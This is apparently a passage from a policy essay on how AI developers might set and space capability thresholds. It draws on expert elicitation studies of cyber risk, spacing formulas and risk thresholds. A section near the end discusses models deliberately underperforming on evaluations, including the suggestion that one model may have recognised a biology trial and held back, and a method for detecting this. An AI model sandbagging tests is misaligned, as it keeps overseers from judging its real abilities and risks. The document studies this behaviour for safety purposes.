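Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the views of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. Most thought that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. The experts disagreed on how many tiers there should be and how to justify any particular threshold.

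### Experts and ordered tasks

In the bookmark method, judges go through questions from easy to hard and imagine a borderline student. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave cybersecurity experts a similar task. The experts considered five problems from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in order of how long the fastest human team had needed. For each problem, they imagined an AI model that could solve it but nothing harder, then estimated the chance that a cybercrime group using the model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25 per cent.

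Nine of the 20 invited experts attended, and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of estimates. The experts worked in two separate groups and had about 15 minutes per problem to read, discuss and revise. The table shows each group's average final estimate.

| Hardest problem the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A, three experts | Group B, two experts |
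|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Exploiting a memory flaw | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| Getting past a filter on Python commands | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Escaping a restricted Python environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Getting past a web firewall | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the same model would help only a little, because real attacks are messier than hacking challenges. Discussion brought estimates closer within each group. On the fourth problem, for example, one member of Group A moved from 40 to 55 per cent after the other two had said 55 and 60. Discussion did not bring the two groups' estimates closer to each other, because the groups never discussed the problems together.

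Suppose a company wanted its threshold at the point where the chance of success reaches 35 per cent. Straight lines drawn between each group's estimates would put the threshold at problems that take the fastest team about 25 minutes for Group A, and 278 minutes for Group B. The members of either group, taken alone, would have appeared to agree reasonably well.

Group A also rated the third problem as less worrying than the second, although it takes people three times as long. One expert explained that the third was more tedious and needed less creativity. By this group's ratings, a company that ordered its tasks by how long they take people would have put these two in the wrong order of danger. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each new problem because they knew the problems were getting harder.

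The study reports a 30 to 35 per cent chance of success for the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. Anterola and colleagues put the best score on Cybench at about 93 per cent, so the higher estimates now apply to existing models.

In a later and larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts about one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The experts considered each of the attack's ten parameters, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack, at five levels of AI ability. Each expert made about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, a process that takes weeks or months.

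The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. Murray and colleagues found that AI available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

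These experiments show that experts can do the task, but that five or nine experts are too few to place a threshold precisely. The experts estimated the risk at each level of ability but were not asked where a threshold should go.

### An illustrative procedure

The following illustrative procedure combines methods from school testing with the proposals above. No developer has tried it. Suppose a company covers three risk domains, with two capability thresholds in each.

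The company begins by writing all six descriptions together, so that phrases such as "significant help" mean the same thing throughout. This includes choosing a baseline for measuring the model's help. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biology, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for cyberattacks. A company that mixed the two baselines could reach different conclusions about equally helpful models.

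It then tests the descriptions on models it already has. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many existing models would pass its upper weapons threshold if the wording were read literally, which it had not intended. The version in force since July refers to substituting for scarce experts. Testing the earlier wording on existing models before adopting it might have exposed the problem.

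Next, two panels of eight experts each meet for each domain and set both of its thresholds in one session. The panels work separately with the same tasks, in shuffled order to reduce the tendency towards rising estimates. For each task, an expert imagines a model that can reliably solve it but nothing harder, and says whether that model meets neither description, only the lower one, or both. "Reliably" needs a numerical definition, such as the "more than nine times out of ten" that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If the two panels put a threshold in very different places, the company rewrites the description and the panels try again. Six panels meeting for two days would take 96 days of experts' time.

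Two members of each panel then review the whole table. They check that the descriptions use the same comparison, that no threshold is far too high or too low for the harm it is meant to prevent, and that the company could have the safeguards for each tier ready in time. They can send a threshold back to its panels with a question, but they can't change it themselves.

It is possible to recruit experts for a review across domains because nobody has to know every domain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the severity of harm from 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each domain. They judged harm rather than AI ability, so the study is evidence that such a panel can be assembled, but not that it would place thresholds well.

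The company then chooses its anchor tasks and stores models from just below and just above each threshold. It also states in advance when it will replace a suite and when it will reconsider the thresholds. If a suite becomes too easy (for instance, if the company's best model passes 80 per cent of the tasks) or its answers leak, the company links a new suite to the old one and keeps the thresholds where they are. If the company rewrites a description, or a laboratory trial shows that models are dangerous at a lower score than the panels thought, it asks the panels to reconsider both thresholds in the domain together.

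*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also advises developers to agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation rather than debate them while it is running. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, gives full credit to reports that state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and which would indicate its absence. If scores above 60 indicate the ability and scores below 40 indicate its absence, the company will need other evidence about a model that scores 50, and it can plan for that before a product is waiting to be released.

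### How far apart tiers should be

A state can check its cuts by looking at the percentage of students in each level, but for AI models these percentages mean little. A more useful check is whether the company would have enough time between two thresholds to prepare the safeguards for the upper one:

minimum gap = growth per year × years of preparation + allowance for measurement error

Suppose the company's models improve by 12 points a year on its scale, and the upper tier's safeguards take six months to build. The models will gain 6 points in that time. If scores have a standard error of 1.8 points, an allowance of 3 points keeps the chance of missing a model that is exactly at a threshold to about 5 per cent. The thresholds should therefore be at least 6 + 3 = 9 points apart.

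*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the risks may take significant resources and lead time to address. Preparation time and the pace of progress will differ between domains. The table applies the rule to three domains with invented numbers. The warning time in the last column is the gap minus the allowance, divided by the growth rate.

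| Risk domain | Gap | Growth per year | Preparation | Allowance | Minimum gap | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 15 | 12 | 6 months | 3 | 9 | 12 months |
| Cyberattack | 8 | 20 | 3 months | 2 | 7 | 3.6 months |
| Automated research | 10 | 16 | 9 months | 4 | 16 | 4.5 months |

Each domain has its own scale, so a gap of 15 in biology can't be compared with a gap of 8 in cyberattack. Expressing the gaps in months puts them on a common scale. The company can then see that it has time to spare in biology, just enough in cyberattack, and half the time it needs in automated research.

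It can't fix this by raising the upper research threshold, because the ability would be just as dangerous. It could start preparing earlier by setting an alert threshold 16 points below the upper threshold and 6 points below the lower one. It could also slow its research models' progress to 8 points a year, or find a way to build the safeguards in four and a half months.

The gap needed between thresholds depends heavily on the forecast growth rate. Anterola and colleagues calculated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose by 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 43.6 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. With six months of preparation and a 3-point allowance, the older rate requires a gap of about 11 points and the newer one about 25. A company that had used the older rate and put its thresholds 12 points apart would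 have had about two and a half months to prepare at the newer rate, instead of six.

Progress also comes in jumps. Mythos Preview scored about 9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, so a single release could have crossed the 9-point gap in the first example. A company that tests its models only every three months should add those three months to the preparation time, which raises the minimum gap in that example from 9 points to 12.

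The rule has the same weakness as the sixfold buffer that Anthropic gave up in 2024, since both depend on predicting how fast models will improve. But Anthropic had made the buffer a commitment, so a poor forecast could put it in breach of its own policy. Under this rule, a poor forecast changes when the company starts work, and the company can repeat the calculation after every new model. It should assume the fastest improvement it considers plausible, because starting too late is worse than starting too early.

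### Danger depends on several skills, and on attackers

A single scale ranks models in one order, but harmful projects usually need several skills. Suppose an attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance that all three succeed is 0.5 per cent. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to 1 per cent. A model that raises the second step from 0.1 to 0.5 makes a smaller improvement to a single step, but raises the overall chance to 2.5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues describe something similar in biology, where models have helped most with finding information, while physical and hands-on steps remain obstacles for attackers. They add that laboratory automation and design tools are reducing those obstacles.

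This is a good argument against putting everything on one scale, but a threshold can require more than one score. For example, the description might apply only to models that score at least 60 on planning and 50 on laboratory guidance. Panels can still place two such thresholds in one session, as long as every model that meets the upper description also meets the lower one. If existing models often meet the upper description but not the lower one, the company faces two separate dangers and should give each its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues set separate thresholds for finding vulnerabilities and for exploiting them, because models are improving at these two hacking skills at different rates.

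The danger also depends on how many attackers there are and what access they have to the model. A model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted customers can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a different factor for each kind of release. A company could apply similar factors when it chooses safeguards and leave attackers out of its capability thresholds, so that a model's tier depends only on the model.

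### Judging models that nobody has seen

If no model has reached a threshold, experts have no borderline model to picture. A list of tasks gives them something definite to imagine, but Groups A and B imagined very different models from the same list. Participants asked whether the model could solve the problem every time or only once, and how well the company under attack would defend itself. Some of the disagreement therefore came from gaps in the question, which better instructions could fill. The rest came from different beliefs about what hacking challenges prove, which more precise wording would not settle.

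Experts may be better at spotting a wrong number than at producing a right one. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 estimates of how likely attackers were to succeed without AI. They had falsified three of the estimates and written reasons to support the false numbers, and the expert objected to all three. This was one person judging attacks that already happen, so it is weak evidence about future models. But it suggests giving panels a provisional threshold to criticise, as long as a second panel starts without one.

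The right experts are also hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and a risk domain well, and that such people are very rare. In their larger study, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. A company that relied on such a simulated panel would probably estimate lower risk at each level of ability and set its thresholds too high.

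Distant tiers are even harder to describe, but the spacing rule limits how far ahead a company has to describe them in detail. If its models gain 12 points a year and the minimum gap is 9 points, it needs a full description of any danger within 9 points of its best model. Dangers further away need only a sentence or two.

The company can also state which evidence it lacks. Anterola and colleagues tried to define a shared threshold for biological weapons but concluded that they could not yet do so, because no existing test covers the whole process from plan to attack, leaves room for higher scores, and has been accepted by researchers at several companies. They instead described the threshold they would set if experts could estimate AI's effect on the steps that hold attackers back. This is much more useful than leaving the threshold undecided, because researchers can see what to measure next.

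### Models that underperform on purpose

A threshold is no use if a model can hide its ability during the test. Suppose the thresholds are 9 points apart, the company's models gain a point a month, and they score 5 points below their true level. The company will notice five months late that they have passed the lower threshold. It then has four months before they pass the upper one, but its safeguards take six. The 3-point allowance does not correct for hidden ability because it covers only random error.

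Anthropic's biology trials, which measured how much a model improved people's plans, show how hard this is to detect. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 Anthropic had chosen in advance as a signal. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the drop could be chance, or that the newer model might have recognised the trial and held back.

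Neither joint standard setting nor setting thresholds one at a time can prevent a model from deliberately underperforming. But the joint procedure produces a long record of answers to the same anchor tasks, which helps to catch it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a method that compares a model's new answers with its earlier ones. It caught 94 to 97 per cent of cases in which a model was following a prompt to underperform on everything or the company running the model had secretly changed it. The method needs earlier honest answers, which a developer won't have if the model has underperformed from the start.

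### Could a joint review weaken a good threshold?

School reviewers sometimes move a cut score to fit the neighbouring ones. For AI, that could mean relaxing a well-supported threshold because the others are more lenient. Risk can differ a lot between domains, even for one model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested how much a model would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The help was most worrying for radiological weapons, a result that an average across domains would have hidden, and least worrying for biological ones. The study concludes that each domain needs its own evaluation.

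Smoothing makes sense for school grades because sixth-grade reading should fall between fifth-grade and seventh-grade reading. Hacking does not fall between biology and automated research, so the results for those two domains are no evidence that the hacking threshold is wrong. The reviewers in the illustrative procedure can therefore question a threshold but not move it. They could still pressure a panel by sending its threshold back several times. Publishing the panel's first choice next to the final one would at least let outsiders see how far the threshold had moved.

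A shared threshold can also become weak because everyone has to accept it. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum compatible with all three companies' wording and arrived at AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the earlier pace produces 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. They read Anthropic's threshold as a year at twice the earlier pace, which also produces 12 extra months of progress.

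But the shared threshold is less strict than the other, because a company that doubled its pace and kept it up for a decade would never reach it. Mythos Preview, at 2.7 times the trend by their calculation, did not reach it either. They call the shared threshold a floor, and companies could still set stricter ones. A company under commercial pressure might prefer to meet only the floor.

### Would risk thresholds be more direct?

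Capability thresholds matter only because of the harm that the capabilities could lead to, so a company could set limits on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

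With risk thresholds, a company could compare biological weapons with cyberattacks in lives or dollars, without deciding whether an AI's abilities in the two areas are equally advanced. It could also count the effect of its safeguards, which a test of ability leaves out. Koessler and colleagues add that a fixed limit makes it harder to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that a little more risk is acceptable.

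The main difficulty is estimating the risk. Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks, without subtracting any damage that better defences would prevent. They chose most of the inputs themselves as illustrations. The total is proportional to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only this input across that interval moves the result from about $14 billion to about $136 billion.

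Whether such uncertainty matters depends on the decision. The whole range is far above $1 billion, a figure that Anterola and colleagues borrowed from a Californian law as a rough limit. On their other assumptions, they can therefore reject unrestricted public access without knowing the exact damage. But the uncertainty matters when a company has to decide how good its safeguards must be. To bring the harm below $1 billion, the safeguards would have to cut it to 1.5 per cent of its level under public access on the central estimate, 7.4 per cent on the lowest and 0.7 per cent on the highest. A company could easily choose the estimate that sets a target its current safeguards already meet.

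Even a fixed limit needs a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns of "risk creep" when developers count only the risk that a new model adds to what is already available. If each new model is allowed to raise a criminal group's chance of success by 2 percentage points over existing models, five models can raise it from 25 to 35 per cent without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a company that uses one may have to hold back a model even though its competitors already offer the same ability.

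Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In the joint procedure, the company could state the highest chance of harm it accepts, and the panels could estimate which tasks a model can solve before its risk exceeds that level. This separates the choice of an acceptable risk, which is a question of values, from the technical question of what a model can do. It doesn't make the technical question easier, as the disagreement between Groups A and B showed.

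It does let different people answer the two questions. Most experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues saw conflicts of interest as a problem in setting thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could set one risk limit for all companies, and panels of specialists could translate it into capability thresholds for each domain.
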